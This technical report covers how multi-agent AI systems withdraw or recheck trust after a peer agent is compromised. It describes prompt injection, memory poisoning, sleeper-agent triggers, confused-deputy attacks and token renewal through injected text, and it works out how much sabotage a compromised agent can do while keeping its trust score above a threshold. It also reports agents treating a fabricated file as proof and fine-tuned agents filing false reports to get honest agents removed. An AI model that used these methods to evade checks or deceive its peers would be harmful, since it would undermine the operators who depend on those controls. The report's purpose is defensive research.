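# Revalidating inherited trust between AI agents after a trusted peer is compromised

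## How agents come to trust one another, and what a later compromise changes

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans the next step of a task, calls software tools to carry it out, reads the result and plans again. When several agents share a task, the one that splits the work and hands out the parts is called the orchestrator. Delegation means handing over a part together with some of the permissions it needs. Agents usually interact by exchanging messages, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, also count as interaction any channel through which one agent can affect what another does or knows, such as a shared folder.

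One agent trusts another, its peer, when it acts on the peer's messages, results or requests without checking them again. Much of this trust is inherited from an earlier decision, made by the agent itself or by someone else. For example, an orchestrator may have vouched for the peer, or the peer may have done good work last week. Inheriting trust saves a lot of checking, but the earlier decision was about the peer as it was then. If an attacker later takes over the peer, or its behaviour changes for some other reason, the peer is compromised, but the trust remains until something withdraws it. Revalidation means checking whether the peer still deserves that trust.

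### A chain from a user to a protected tool

Khan and Syed (2026) illustrate the problem with a short chain in *Agent-ZTA*, a proposed model for authorising agents. A user delegates a task to agent A. A delegates a limited subtask to agent B, B delegates part of that to agent C, and C calls a protected tool. Suppose, for example, that the tool is a company's database of supplier records and that C is allowed to read and write entries in it.

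Every delegation is valid at the start. An attacker later compromises A, but C keeps the same key and permissions. The database checks both and accepts C's write, even though the task behind it now comes from an agent under the attacker's control. Khan and Syed do not call this check defective, since it had no information about A. Ordinary defences also have little to detect, because the attacker stole no credential from C, forged no signature and asked for nothing outside C's permissions.

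Harm can also spread up the chain. C may read a malicious document and return a tainted result to B, which passes it on to A. A and B are then relying on an outdated judgement.

### Three forms of inherited trust

C may have up to three separate grounds for trusting B, and each gives a compromised B something different to work with.

One reason C accepts B's authority to instruct it is that B belongs to the same system. Reid and colleagues observe that trust within a single organisation rests on provenance, because the same organisation deployed every agent. Receiving agents tend to assume that someone has sanctioned a request from upstream, and developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes the same weakness as trust in peer messages "by role/rank".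 *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists cases where checks get lost in a similar way: one agent validates something and the next assumes the validation has happened, or one agent picks a tool and the next confirms only that the tool exists.

A compromised B can exploit this trust to act with permissions it never had. For example, B asks C to change a supplier's bank details, and C, which has write access to the database, makes the change. Security engineers call an agent in C's position a confused deputy. Whether a given model obeys such a request has to be tested, and the result determines how useful this form of trust is to an attacker.

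An agent may also trust another because it holds a delegated credential. A credential is data, typically a signed token, that proves an identity or a permission to whoever checks it. A careful system narrows the permissions at each step, so that no agent can pass on more than it received. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in subagents in its coding agent, Claude Code, inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them. Subagents also inherit that conversation's tools, except those that two filters remove. A "fork", a subagent that continues from the parent's own conversation, skips both filters and receives exactly the parent's tools.

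A compromised B can do everything its credential permits, including delegating work, until the credential expires or someone revokes it. If A is compromised instead, B and C still hold working credentials that trace back to it. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, makes a child agent's credential expire no later than its parent's, and revoking the parent's credential invalidates every credential below it. Without such a link, subagents can keep working after their supervisor has stopped, which Reid and colleagues list among the basic failures. Narrowing each credential also does not limit what the agents can do in total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user authorises one purchase, but the agent delegates to two buyers with a limit of one item each, and each buys one. A compromised delegator could deliberately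 exceed the user's authorisation in this way.

The remaining ground for trust is a good record, either a trust score computed from past behaviour or notes from earlier dealings that an agent stores and reads back. A compromised peer with a good record attracts less scrutiny, and the record may describe an agent other than the compromised one. *KYA* (2026), which proposes a trust layer for autonomous systems, reproduces an attack on a group of agents that process loan applications. The orchestrator's static score stayed at 61, in the "high" band, while a compromised subagent that verified documents spread its influence upward through the orchestrator.

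Stored notes can outlast the agent that wrote them. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Asked to look it up, an agent running Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. This was an error, but an attacker could plant such a file deliberately, and removing the agent that planted it would not remove the file.

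Withdrawing one form of trust leaves the others in place. Revoking B's token stops B from calling the database directly, but C may still use its own token to carry out B's written instructions, and A may still consult what B wrote into shared memory last month.

### How a trusted agent turns

Agents go bad in several ways, and the delay between the attacker's move and its effect varies a great deal.

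| Way of turning | What changes | When the effect appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's input, which the agent follows as if it were a legitimate instruction | At once, or later in the same session |
| Stolen keys | The party using the identity; the agent itself may be intact | When the thief first uses the key |
| Poisoned memory | Notes that the agent reads back in later sessions | Possibly weeks later |
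| Changed tool or model | Software the agent depends on, often under the same name | At the first use after the change |
| Hidden trigger | Nothing visible at run time; training put the behaviour into the model's weights | When the trigger occurs, if it ever does |

Chu sorts attacks by this delay and explains why the slow ones are hard to catch. When an attacker poisons an agent's memory, planting the entry looks like an ordinary write and its later effect looks like an ordinary read, so no single session contains evidence of both. Planting can also be easy. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that gets false entries into an agent's memory through ordinary queries alone, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. A hidden trigger leaves no trace in memory, and Chu cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove triggers that the researchers had trained into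 models.

A tool can start behaving differently without any visible change. Zhou and Zhang describe one that keeps its name and the arguments it accepts but starts forwarding data to an outside service. A permission granted before the change now also covers this disclosure, which nobody approved.

Delay also helps the attacker where trust depends on an agent's record, because an agent with a dormant trigger can earn trust by doing honest work until the trigger fires. *DynaTrust* (2026) presents a defence based on trust scores. In its 100-turn case study, a planted sleeper agent's score fell below the isolation threshold only at turn 69.

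### Identity is not integrity

Requiring agents to prove who they are is worthwhile, because many systems lack even this check. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) notes that agents publish their identity and capabilities as metadata for other agents to read, that orchestration systems accept this metadata without verifying it, and that forged descriptions can change which agent an orchestrator chooses.

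Even if only B can use its signing key, a valid signature confirms only that a message came from B, not what has happened to B since A chose it. B still has its key after a prompt injection, so its signature still verifies. The same is true of poisoned memory, a changed tool or a hidden trigger. If someone else signs with B's stolen key, the check also gets the sender wrong, because a signature shows only that the signer had the key.

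In Claude Code, for example, a subagent is a text file, and according to Anthropic's documentation, its identity comes only from the name field in that file. When someone edits the instructions below the name, the next delegation normally uses the new version without a restart. A peer that identifies the subagent only by name would therefore treat it as the same subagent after the edit.

Khan and Syed therefore separate the question of who is acting from the question of whether that actor should perform this operation now. Answering the second question requires fresh information, some of which comes from attestation, signed evidence about what software is running and in what state. But an uncompromised C may be carrying out a task from a compromised A, so checking only the caller is not enough.

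### The exposure window

Once A has turned, the damage depends on how long others go on acting on the trust it held. That interval is the exposure window, and it has three parts:

*W* = *d* + *s* + *c*

Here *d* is the time until a person or monitor detects the compromise, and *s* is the time the notice then takes to reach every party that relies on A. Those parties may have cached earlier decisions to avoid a fresh check each time, and *c* is the longest time such a decision stays valid after the notice arrives.

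Suppose that detection takes 20 minutes, the notice takes 2 to spread, and a cached decision lasts up to 5. The window is then up to 20 + 2 + 5 = 27 minutes. If C makes ten calls a minute using A's delegation, it can make up to 270 calls in that time. Instant notices and no caching would still leave the 200 calls made before detection. Halving the detection time would prevent 100 calls, while removing the cache would prevent up to 50.

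The cache term can be much larger than it looks. If the system checks C's permission only at the start of an hour-long task, that check acts as a cached decision valid for up to 60 minutes. The window then grows to 82 minutes and the count to 820 actions. This is why Reid and colleagues want a revocation, the withdrawal of a credential or delegation before its expiry, to interrupt work already under way.

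Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, or recall information from anyone who has received it. If a request times out, revocation blocks a second attempt but does not show whether the first one succeeded.

Token expiry limits the damage from an unnoticed compromise only if the compromised agent cannot get a new token. In that case, a token that expires after 15 minutes limits the damage to 15 minutes, or 150 calls. But suppose B renews its token automatically by signing a request with its key. An attacker who steers B through injected text can make B sign that request too. The signature is valid and the issuer has received no warning, so it renews the token. Over an eight-hour day, B collects 32 of these tokens in succession and makes 4,800 calls.

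An attacker who copied only the token, and has no access to the key, loses access when the token expires. Expiry also ends a compromised agent's access if nobody renews the token after the task ends, or if renewal requires a test that the agent fails. If the issuer refuses renewal and the tool checks the expiry time at every call, access can last no longer than the time left on the token. This protection depends on what the issuer checks at renewal, and most kinds of compromised agent can pass a check of the signature alone. C's habit of obeying B and B's notes in shared memory can also outlast the token, unless someone gives them an expiry date too.

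### What each kind of evidence can settle

Different kinds of research on this problem address different parts of the window. Formal models specify which operations B and C should lose, given a reliable signal that A has been compromised. Khan and Syed assume that this signal comes from outside the model, and they present their worked examples as consequences of a chosen policy, with no measurements. Models of earned trust show how fast a trust score falls under assumed behaviour. Neither kind of model can provide a realistic estimate of *d*.

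Controlled experiments can measure how often particular models obey a compromised peer and how many turns a detector needs before it reacts, so they give *d* in turns rather than minutes. They mostly test fast attacks. Across 116 papers published up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks spanning several sessions or payloads dormant in a model's weights. Chu classified the papers alone and left out most industry reports, so the exact counts are uncertain, but classification errors are less likely to explain why no such benchmark turned up at all.

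Protocol tests can measure *s* and *c* directly because the tester knows when revocation occurs, but they measure only from detection onward and so omit *d*. Attestation designs show which changes to an agent's software a remote party could detect in principle. Reports from deployed systems document failures and sometimes how long they lasted, but they don't provide a failure rate because nobody counts the systems that didn't fail. Few deployments are available to report on, too. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design. The main exception was coding tools that start parallel workers.

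## Formal models of which agents should lose authority

Once an operator knows that A has been compromised, the system still has to work out which other agents lose authority, and how much. Cutting off every agent that ever worked for A would stop a lot of legitimate work, but cutting off only A could leave C writing to the supplier database on A's instructions. Two models give exact rules for this. Agent-ZTA (Khan and Syed, 2026) keeps every delegation in place and restricts what an agent may currently do with it. VERA (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) withdraws delegations and computes which agents have none left. Both rules have trouble with an agent that works for two delegators when one of them is compromised.

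### Agent-ZTA: permissions an agent holds but cannot use

Khan and Syed take the term zero trust architecture (ZTA) from Special Publication 800-207, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2020. They summarize zero trust as meaning that a system does not trust a request merely because it comes from the right network, and that it evaluates access explicitly at each relevant boundary. Applied to agents, this means checking the caller at every tool call. Khan and Syed also check the agents above the caller.

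The model follows one delegation path at a time, here from the user through A and B to C. Each delegation on the path carries a set of permitted operations, and C's delegated bound, *D*, can contain only operations that appear in every one of those sets. If the user gives A read, write and delete, A passes all three to B, and B passes read and write to C, then *D* is {read, write}. Security events do not change *D*. They change *E*(*t*), the set of operations that C can exercise at time *t*, and the model requires at every moment that

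*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*

This holds because the system computes *E*(*t*) by removing operations from *D*. A favourable security report can restore an operation that an earlier report removed, but can't add one that C never had.

Each agent has one of four security states: normal, degraded, compromised or unavailable. An outside monitor reports the first three. The system marks the state as unavailable when the record is missing, too old or impossible to verify, and it never treats a missing record as evidence that the agent is normal.

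An agent's ancestors are the parties above it on the path. The operator's policy names the relevant ancestors for each operation and specifies what each of their states rules out. C's request goes through only if the operation is in *D* and both C's own state and the state of every relevant ancestor allow it. If a required record is unavailable, the default is to refuse. A permit covers a single request, so the next request needs the whole check again.

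Khan and Syed work through a policy in which A is relevant to C's writes but not to its reads:

| Situation | C can read | C can write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is normal | Yes | Yes |
| A is degraded | Yes | No |
| A's record is missing or stale | Yes | No |
| An agent outside the path is degraded | Yes | Yes |

C's credential is the same in every row. A tool that checked only the credential would allow the write in all four.

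Khan and Syed call this policy illustrative, and operators shouldn't copy it without thinking. Letting C keep reading is harmless only if what C reads doesn't reach A. In the supplier chain, C returns its results to B, and B returns them to A. If an attacker controls A, C's permitted reads therefore give the attacker the supplier records. An operator would want A to be relevant to any read whose result is passed back up the chain.

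An event can also trigger reassessment in the other direction. Suppose C reads a malicious document and a monitor reports it, identifying both C and the branch, meaning the delegation path and task in which the event happened. The policy can then mark B's work on that branch for reassessment, since B may have used C's results. Khan and Syed distinguish this from a finding that B is compromised, and B's other tasks continue under their own checks.

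A branch runs in one of three modes. Normal mode adds no restriction, restricted mode allows only a configured set of operations, and jail mode allows only a set that excludes sensitive operations and may be empty. In one example, a jailed branch may read approved diagnostic material but may not write, publish to the network or delegate further. *D* still applies in every mode. Unless the agent's process runs in a real sandbox, the model guarantees only that the protected tools will refuse disallowed requests.

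Khan and Syed prove five properties, most of which follow quickly from the definitions. For instance, C is restricted after A degrades only if the policy contains that restriction. Suppose a policy's author forbids writes when A is degraded but forgets to do so when A is compromised. C then regains write access as A gets worse, even though *E*(*t*) ⊆ *D* still holds. Requiring that a worse state never permit more would prevent this. Khan and Syed state this condition but leave it to the policy's author to meet it.

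They also acknowledge that an ordinary policy engine could apply the same restrictions if someone supplied it with the states of upstream agents. They add a precise account of which agents matter for each request. Without measurements, it is unknown whether this improves on a well-configured existing system. They outline a comparison with a system that checks only the caller, but did not run it.

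The model allows for revalidation. When an accepted record shows that A's state has improved, *E*(*t*) can grow again, up to *D*. However, the model doesn't specify what A would have to do to get that record.

### VERA: which agents have any authority left

Agent-ZTA evaluates the path behind one request, but many agents have several delegators. A scheduling agent and a billing agent may both use the same specialist, and if one withdraws its delegation, the specialist should not necessarily lose all its authority.

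VERA, short for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, therefore starts from the whole delegation graph. Agents are nodes, and an edge from A to C means that A has delegated authority to C. Roots are starting points that every checking party trusts in advance. Liu and colleagues assume that delegations are alternatives, so an agent has authority as long as at least one unrevoked path leads to it from a root. Write reach(*G*) for the set of agents with such a path in graph *G*. Revoking an edge *e* should then remove exactly

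reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

These are the agents that had a path before the revocation and have none after it, because every path they had ran through *e*.

Suppose the root delegates to A and B, both of them delegate to C, and C delegates to D (here an agent, not the bound from Agent-ZTA). All four agents are reachable. If A withdraws its delegation to C, C is still reachable through B, and D through C. The set of reachable agents does not change, so the revocation should remove no agents.

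A tree cascade instead removes the agent at the end of the withdrawn edge and every agent below it, which is correct if each agent has only one parent. Here it removes C and D, although both still have a valid path. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation and measure it by the number of agents that lose authority they should have kept. It interrupts legitimate work, whereas under-revocation, measured by the number of agents that keep authority they should have lost, leaves a security hole.

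Organisational boundaries cause under-revocation. Suppose the graph is a chain from the root to A to C to D, where one organisation runs A and C and another runs D. Revoking the edge from A to C should remove both C and D. If the first organisation's revocation system covers only its own agents, it removes C and misses D. Common tools have similar limits. Liu and colleagues point out that deleting a role binding in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, affects only one namespace, and that an OAuth access token is revoked by the server that issued it.

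If A were compromised, an operator would more likely cut the edge from the root to A. In the graph with two delegators, this removes only A, because C and D stay active through B. VERA computes the set separately for each permission, so if only A had given C write access, C would lose it and keep whatever B had granted. Agent-ZTA also does not combine permissions from separate paths.

The effects of simultaneous revocations can't be computed separately and then combined. Suppose an operator withdraws A's and B's delegations to C together. Computed separately, neither withdrawal removes any agent, because each calculation still counts the other delegation as valid. Combining the two results therefore leaves C and D active with no valid path. Deleting both edges before computing reachability correctly removes C and D. Processing the withdrawals one after the other also works, provided that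 each calculation starts from the graph the previous one left.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the shortcut fails in randomly generated graphs. They sampled 39,991 sets of two to four delegations, with all the delegations in a set leading to the same agent. Uniting the separate results missed at least one agent in 21.25% of cases on average, and at worst it missed five. They deliberately sampled cases where the error can occur, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary operations. But an operator responding to an incident is likely to withdraw several delegations together, which is when the shortcut can fail.

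Evaluating the formula requires the graph, which an outside party such as the owner of the supplier database may not have. VERA can instead send that party a proof that lists the agents to remove and the survivors. The proof includes a signed path with no revoked edge for each survivor, and a complete, signed list of incoming delegations for each agent to be removed, so that nobody can hide a surviving path. Together the two lists must match a signed roster, which prevents an issuer from leaving an agent off both. In the prototype, checking a proof for a graph of 2,000 agents took a median of 464 milliseconds. A system runs this check when it receives a revocation, not at every tool call.

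### What 500 replayed workflows can show

Liu and colleagues tested the rule in a more realistic setting using LangGraph, a framework for building workflows out of several agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, which produced 500 traces containing 2,000 signed delegations. They then withdrew delegations from the recorded graphs and compared ways of deciding which agents should lose authority.

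In 320 cases, the agent that lost a delegation still had another delegator. VERA's rule kept the agent active in every case, while a tree cascade always removed it. The tree cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. A cascade confined to one organisation did so in 49.0%, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where the set of agents to remove crossed an organisational boundary.

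Liu and colleagues define the correct answer by the same formula that VERA computes, so its perfect score of 320 out of 320 shows that the software implements the formula. The test could not have shown that the formula is the right response to a compromise. The 20 repetitions add little evidence because they were deterministic repeats of the same workflow on the same input. Liu and colleagues therefore use the 25 combinations as their units when they describe the shape of the graphs.

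An agent had more than one delegator in 13 of the 25 combinations, and 8 involved sharing across organisations. The researchers used their own workloads, so it is unclear how common such sharing is elsewhere. They also extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications written by other people, and 31 of those graphs contained a node with several parents. However, an arrow in such a graph may mean only that one step runs after another, without any grant of authority.

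The replay applied revocations to recorded graphs, and no agent turned hostile during it. The test therefore covers how authority is recorded and revoked, but not anything a compromised A might have told C.

One baseline, which rechecked every agent against the complete graph, also gave the right answer in all 1,960 cases. An organisation that holds the whole graph can do the same without VERA's proofs, which offer an advantage only to parties that cannot see the whole graph or would rather not disclose it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) also checks the graph directly, evaluating its current state at each authorisation decision. Its delegations can carry conditions, an expiry time or a limit on how many times agents may pass them on.

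### Surviving authority and poisoned state

Both models can be applied to the same incident. Suppose A and B have each given C write access to the supplier database. An attacker takes over A at 10:00. At 10:05, A sends C a note with a false bank account for one supplier, which C stores in its memory. A monitor reports A at 10:20, and the operator cuts the edge from the root to A. At 10:30, B asks C to update the supplier records. C consults its memory and writes the attacker's account number into the database.

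VERA allows this, because C has a valid path through B. Every signature and delegation behind the write is genuine.

Agent-ZTA also allows the write. The request's path runs from the root through B to C, and under the model's rules, an event at an agent outside that path, such as A, has no effect on the request. To block the write, someone would have to submit a further report that C itself had taken in tainted content and attach it to the branch through B. Khan and Syed present the separation of branches as a way to keep unrelated work going. This works as long as the branches are also separate inside the agent, but here C's memory connects them.

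Both models' guarantees hold in this example. Liu and colleagues define who has authority and make no claim about what an agent has read. They also accept that withdrawing one delegation is the wrong response to some incidents, such as key compromise, where revoking a whole node or all of an organisation's agents may be appropriate. Revoking C entirely would have prevented the false entry, but it would also have cut off D, whose only path runs through C, and deprived B of a specialist that might have needed only one note deleted.

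A narrower response requires a record of where A's content went. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, makes such a record a requirement. When an operator discovers a violation, the system must be able to find every result derived from it, across all later agents and steps, because one unauthorised access early in a chain may taint everything after it. That calls for a graph of data flow alongside the graph of delegation, and the two can give very different answers. In the supplier example they would look like this:

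| Agent | Authority after the cut | Content from A since 10:00 | Reasonable response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | Source of the note | Keep it isolated |
| B | Intact | Possibly, through C's results | Review what C returned |
| C | Intact, through B | Yes, in memory | Suspend writes, remove the note, check C again |
| D | Intact, through C | Possibly, through C's instructions | Review tasks received since 10:05 |

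Agent-ZTA's restricted mode could enforce the suspension in C's row, and VERA could establish that C is worth saving because B still has a claim on it, but the third column is missing.

Several research systems try to supply something like it. Zhou and Zhang describe Fides, which tracks confidentiality and integrity labels throughout an agent's work, and SafeFlow, which passes risk labels through a graph of tasks, messages, tool events and agent states. SafeFlow uses a model to annotate the risks, so an annotation may be wrong. Precision is also a problem, because a language model's output can depend on anything in its input. A cautious tracker would mark everything C wrote while the note was in its input, and B would then have to discard good work. A more permissive tracker would clear some outputs that the note had influenced. This is the same trade-off between over-revocation and under-revocation,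 but data has no exact formula like VERA's to settle it.

### What the rules take for granted

Both models assume that parts of the surrounding system can be trusted. Khan and Syed exclude attackers who control the policy, the component that makes decisions or the component that enforces them, as well as any access that bypasses enforcement. Liu and colleagues assume that checking parties already hold the correct public keys and that no organisation signs contradictory records. Their result is exact only for revocations the checking party has received, and they leave late or suppressed notices to a separate delivery system.

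These mechanisms can fail without an attacker. Tallam reports a fault in a production platform whose gateway was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When the gateway could not attach a session to its workspace, it fell back to a global login, and later requests reached resources outside the intended limits. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead. Agent-ZTA refuses by default when a required record is missing. This is meant to prevent such errors, but it also stops legitimate work whenever records arrive late.

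The delegation records also have to be genuine, and an experiment shows how a participant could falsify them. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested delegation over Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to exchange tasks. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 adversarial conditions. The remaining test exposed the lack of a mechanism for narrowing the meaning of the authority as it passes along the chain.

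In a separate experiment by Donno and colleagues, which matters more for a compromised peer, the prototype protected its authorisation evidence with an HMAC, a checksum created and verified with the same secret key. An authorised intermediary with that key could change the authority in the record and produce valid evidence for the altered version. If B were compromised while holding the key, it could give C a larger bound than A had allowed, and Agent-ZTA would calculate correctly from a false *D*. VERA avoids this weakness because the delegating agent's organisation signs each delegation with a private key that the checking parties do not have.

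It is harder to ensure that delegation records are complete than that they are authentic. In the LangGraph study, an event counted as a delegation only if it recorded a caller, a recipient, a permission and the organisations involved. But agents can influence one another without delegating. If A leaves instructions in a shared folder and C follows them, the delegation graph may have no edge to revoke and no path that includes A.

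Finally, neither model covers how a compromise is detected. VERA begins when someone decides to revoke a delegation, and Agent-ZTA begins when it accepts a report. Agent-ZTA's limit on the age of records helps when a monitor goes silent. For example, if A's record must be no more than five minutes old, C's writes stop within five minutes of the last report. But C can keep writing indefinitely if the monitor keeps reporting a compromised A as normal. Trust scores are one possible way to detect the compromise, though they have weaknesses of their own.

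### Authority that needs fresh justification

Tallam studies a broader problem called authorization propagation, which is how to keep access rules intact while agents retrieve data, delegate work and combine results. Tallam divides it into three parts: limiting the authority passed down a chain, preventing permitted pieces of data from revealing something forbidden when combined, and handling permissions that change during the work. The paper derives seven requirements from this but deliberately proposes no architecture. The requirements include a separate identity with bounded permissions for each agent, a check at every retrieval of data and a single record of all authorisations in a workflow.

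Tallam compares three times at which a system can check for changed permissions: when the workflow starts, at each access and before it delivers the result. If the delegator A is compromised, a check only at the start leaves C working until the task ends. A check at each access stops C's next call once a monitor has reported A, although it may leave the task half finished. A check before delivery can withhold the final report from A but does nothing about entries C has already written, so checking only then is too late for an agent with write access. Tallam treats the timing as a policy decision that depends on the organisation's tolerance for risk.

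According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), proposals in this area largely agree that systems should record the chain, narrow the scope at each step, bind authority to a task or a call, and produce evidence for audit. The survey warns against treating this as a settled consensus, because the agreement rests on a few early sources with a shared intuition about design.

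*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) goes further than these principles by tying an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. In this design, called ACCA, evidence counts only while it is both valid and applicable. If testers approve version 17 of an agent's software and the agent then updates itself to version 18, the test result is still genuine and unexpired, but it may not apply to the new version. Evidence that counts supports claims, such as that the agent executes orders reliably. A policy converts those claims into the agent's current authority, within a ceiling that the user or organisation has set. The ceiling corresponds to *D* in Agent-ZTA, and the current authority corresponds to *E*(*t*).

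Agent-ZTA needs a report that an agent's security has deteriorated before it restricts the agent. ACCA can reduce an agent's authority when the justification for that authority has lapsed, even if nobody has shown that anything is wrong. This suits a peer whose model or tools have changed, because the system has to detect the change but does not have to prove that the new model is hostile. Prompt injection is harder to handle, since the model, tools and credentials all stay the same. In Shajari's example, a trading agent has begun to follow instructions in retrieved text. A monitor has to detect this before the policy can respond, which it does by letting the agent propose orders of up to $1,000 but removing its power to execute them.

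Of these models, ACCA also has the fullest account of how authority returns. After a relevant change, a policy can restrict the agent to a sandbox or to human-approved actions until new tests justify more authority, keep only the powers whose evidence still applies, or leave everything in place if the earlier evidence explicitly covers the change. New evidence can then restore authority up to the ceiling. Shajari does not treat the agent's identity as decisive, so an agent may have to requalify even if it keeps its name and credentials.

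This could help with the poisoned note, because ACCA counts an agent's stored memory as part of the state on which evidence may depend. An operator could declare that C's test results apply only while its memory contains nothing from a compromised peer. The report about A would then suspend C's write access even though B's delegation remained valid, and C could regain it after a clean-up and a new test. The operator would have to declare that dependency in advance and track what C had stored. Shajari leaves how to discover undeclared dependencies as an open research problem.

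Unlike Agent-ZTA, ACCA has a prototype, though a limited one. Shajari ran scenario tests on a trading system with a simulated broker. ACCA increases a version number whenever an agent's authority changes, and in the tests a local gateway rejected orders approved under an older number. Authority also shrank and recovered as the applicable evidence changed. The tests did not demonstrate ACCA's delegation properties, so whether authority would shrink correctly along a chain of agents remains untested.

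## Mathematical models of trust earned by past behaviour

VERA and Agent-ZTA restrict an agent only after someone reports a compromise. A trust score falls when a peer's work gets worse, so other agents can automatically stop relying on the peer once its score drops below a threshold. How soon that happens depends on the formula used to calculate the score. The main formulas are about two decades old and come from research on online auctions, file sharing and wireless networks.

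### The beta model

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for buyers and sellers who have never met. They treat a participant as having some unknown probability of behaving well and estimate it from *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones:

*α* = *r* + 1, *β* = *s* + 1

score = *α* / (*α* + *β*) = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the unknown probability is, given the record. A stranger starts at Beta(1,1), where every value is equally plausible and the score is 0.5. After seven good outcomes and one bad one, the score is 8/10 = 0.8. A mixed outcome can add, say, 0.5 to each count. DynaTrust, the defence against sleeper agents mentioned earlier, uses this kind of score.

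The worked numbers from here on are illustrations calculated from the formulas, except where a source reports them. Suppose agent B has done 100 tasks well, so its score is 101/102, or 0.99. An attacker then takes over B, and B does every later task badly. After *n* bad tasks, its score is 101 / (102 + *n*). If A stops using B when the score falls below 0.3, that takes 235 bad tasks in a row. At ten tasks a minute, this is more than 23 minutes, even if A recognises every bad task immediately.

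A longer record lengthens the delay. After 1,000 good tasks, B could do 2,334 bad ones and still be above the threshold. The formula gives the first task as much weight as the latest because it assumes that B's probability of behaving well never changes, which is false when B is compromised.

### Penalties and forgetting

One remedy is an asymmetric penalty, which counts each bad outcome *p* times. With *p* = 10, B's score after *n* bad tasks is 101 / (102 + 10*n*), which first falls below 0.3 at *n* = 24.

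Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor *λ* between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies both existing counts by *λ*. With *λ* = 0.9, an outcome from ten tasks ago counts for about 0.35 of a new one. If each outcome has a weight of 1, neither count can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so even a flawless peer scores at most 11/12, or 0.92. Thirteen bad tasks then bring B's score below 0.3, however long its good record. But a peer with a long bad record also needs only 13 good tasks to climb above 0.7.

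| Rule | Bad tasks in a row to fall below 0.3, after 100 good | Good tasks in a row to rise above 0.7, after 100 bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights, no forgetting | 235 | 235 |
| Bad tasks count tenfold, no forgetting | 24 | 2,335 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9, equal weights | 13 | 13 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9, bad tasks count tenfold | 3 | 32 |

The last rule looks best against a peer that starts misbehaving, but it also isolates an honest peer after three mistakes in a row. Jøsang and Ismail show that stronger forgetting (a lower *λ*) makes the score settle faster but at a less extreme value. At *λ* = 0, only the latest outcome counts, so even a perfect peer scores 2/3.

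Their formula discounts older outcomes each time a new one is recorded, so a peer can erase a bad record by rushing through trivial tasks. At ten tasks a minute, 13 good outcomes take less than a minute and a half. Discounting outcomes by age instead would prevent this, but peers would then lose their records while idle. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a protocol for knowledge bases maintained by several agents, warns that if decay is too fast, honest agents lose the reputation they earned when they take part less for a while.

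### How much bad behaviour a threshold permits

A compromised peer doesn't have to do everything badly. Suppose A uses B as long as B's score is at least *t*, and nothing is forgotten. A fraction *b* of B's acts are bad, and each bad act counts *p* times. After *N* acts, the good ones contribute (1 − *b*)*N* and the bad ones *pbN*. As *N* grows, the starting counts of 1 stop mattering and the score approaches

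(1 − *b*) / (1 − *b* + *pb*)

This is at least *t* when (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*) ≥ *tpb*. Solving for *b* gives

*b* ≤ (1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* + *tp*)

With *t* = 0.3 and equal weights, B can behave badly 70% of the time and stay in use. With *p* = 10, B can still sabotage up to 0.7/3.7, or about 19%, of its tasks indefinitely. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts this to 1.1%, but an honest peer that gets 5% of its tasks wrong would settle at a score of about 0.66, so A would drop it too.

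These limits apply only to the bad acts that A recognises. If A's monitor catches half of all bad acts and records the rest as good, the 19% limit becomes 38%.

Forgetting speeds up the response to a peer that starts doing only bad work, but it does little to reduce the share of bad tasks permitted to a peer that mixes good and bad work. With *λ* = 0.9 and equal weights, B can repeat a cycle of one good task and two bad ones without its score falling below 0.33.

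An escalating penalty can close the gap. If the first bad act counts once, the second twice, the third three times and so on, the total penalty grows with the square of the number of bad acts, and any constant share of bad behaviour eventually takes the score below the threshold. Honest errors count too, so a peer that gets 5% of its tasks wrong would fall below 0.3 after about 1,750 tasks. A system with this rule needs a way to clear old mistakes, which an attacker may also be able to use.

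In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested escalating penalties on language-model agents that could report one another for breaking rules. Their three simulations covered marketing on social media, competition between chatbots and a shared fishery. Half the agents were bad actors, and some of these bad actors ran on a model fine-tuned on unrelated material such as insecure code or bad medical advice. The fine-tuned agents filed false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to misuse the reports. When any report was enough to remove an agent, these false reports removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot simulations.

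The most robust mechanism kept a reliability score for each reporter and penalised repeated false reports more heavily. At its best, it removed half as many good agents as the simple rule while removing bad agents at the same rate. A trust score built from other agents' complaints needs a similar safeguard. Without one, a compromised peer can use complaints to isolate the agents that might expose it.

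### When one act outweighs the average

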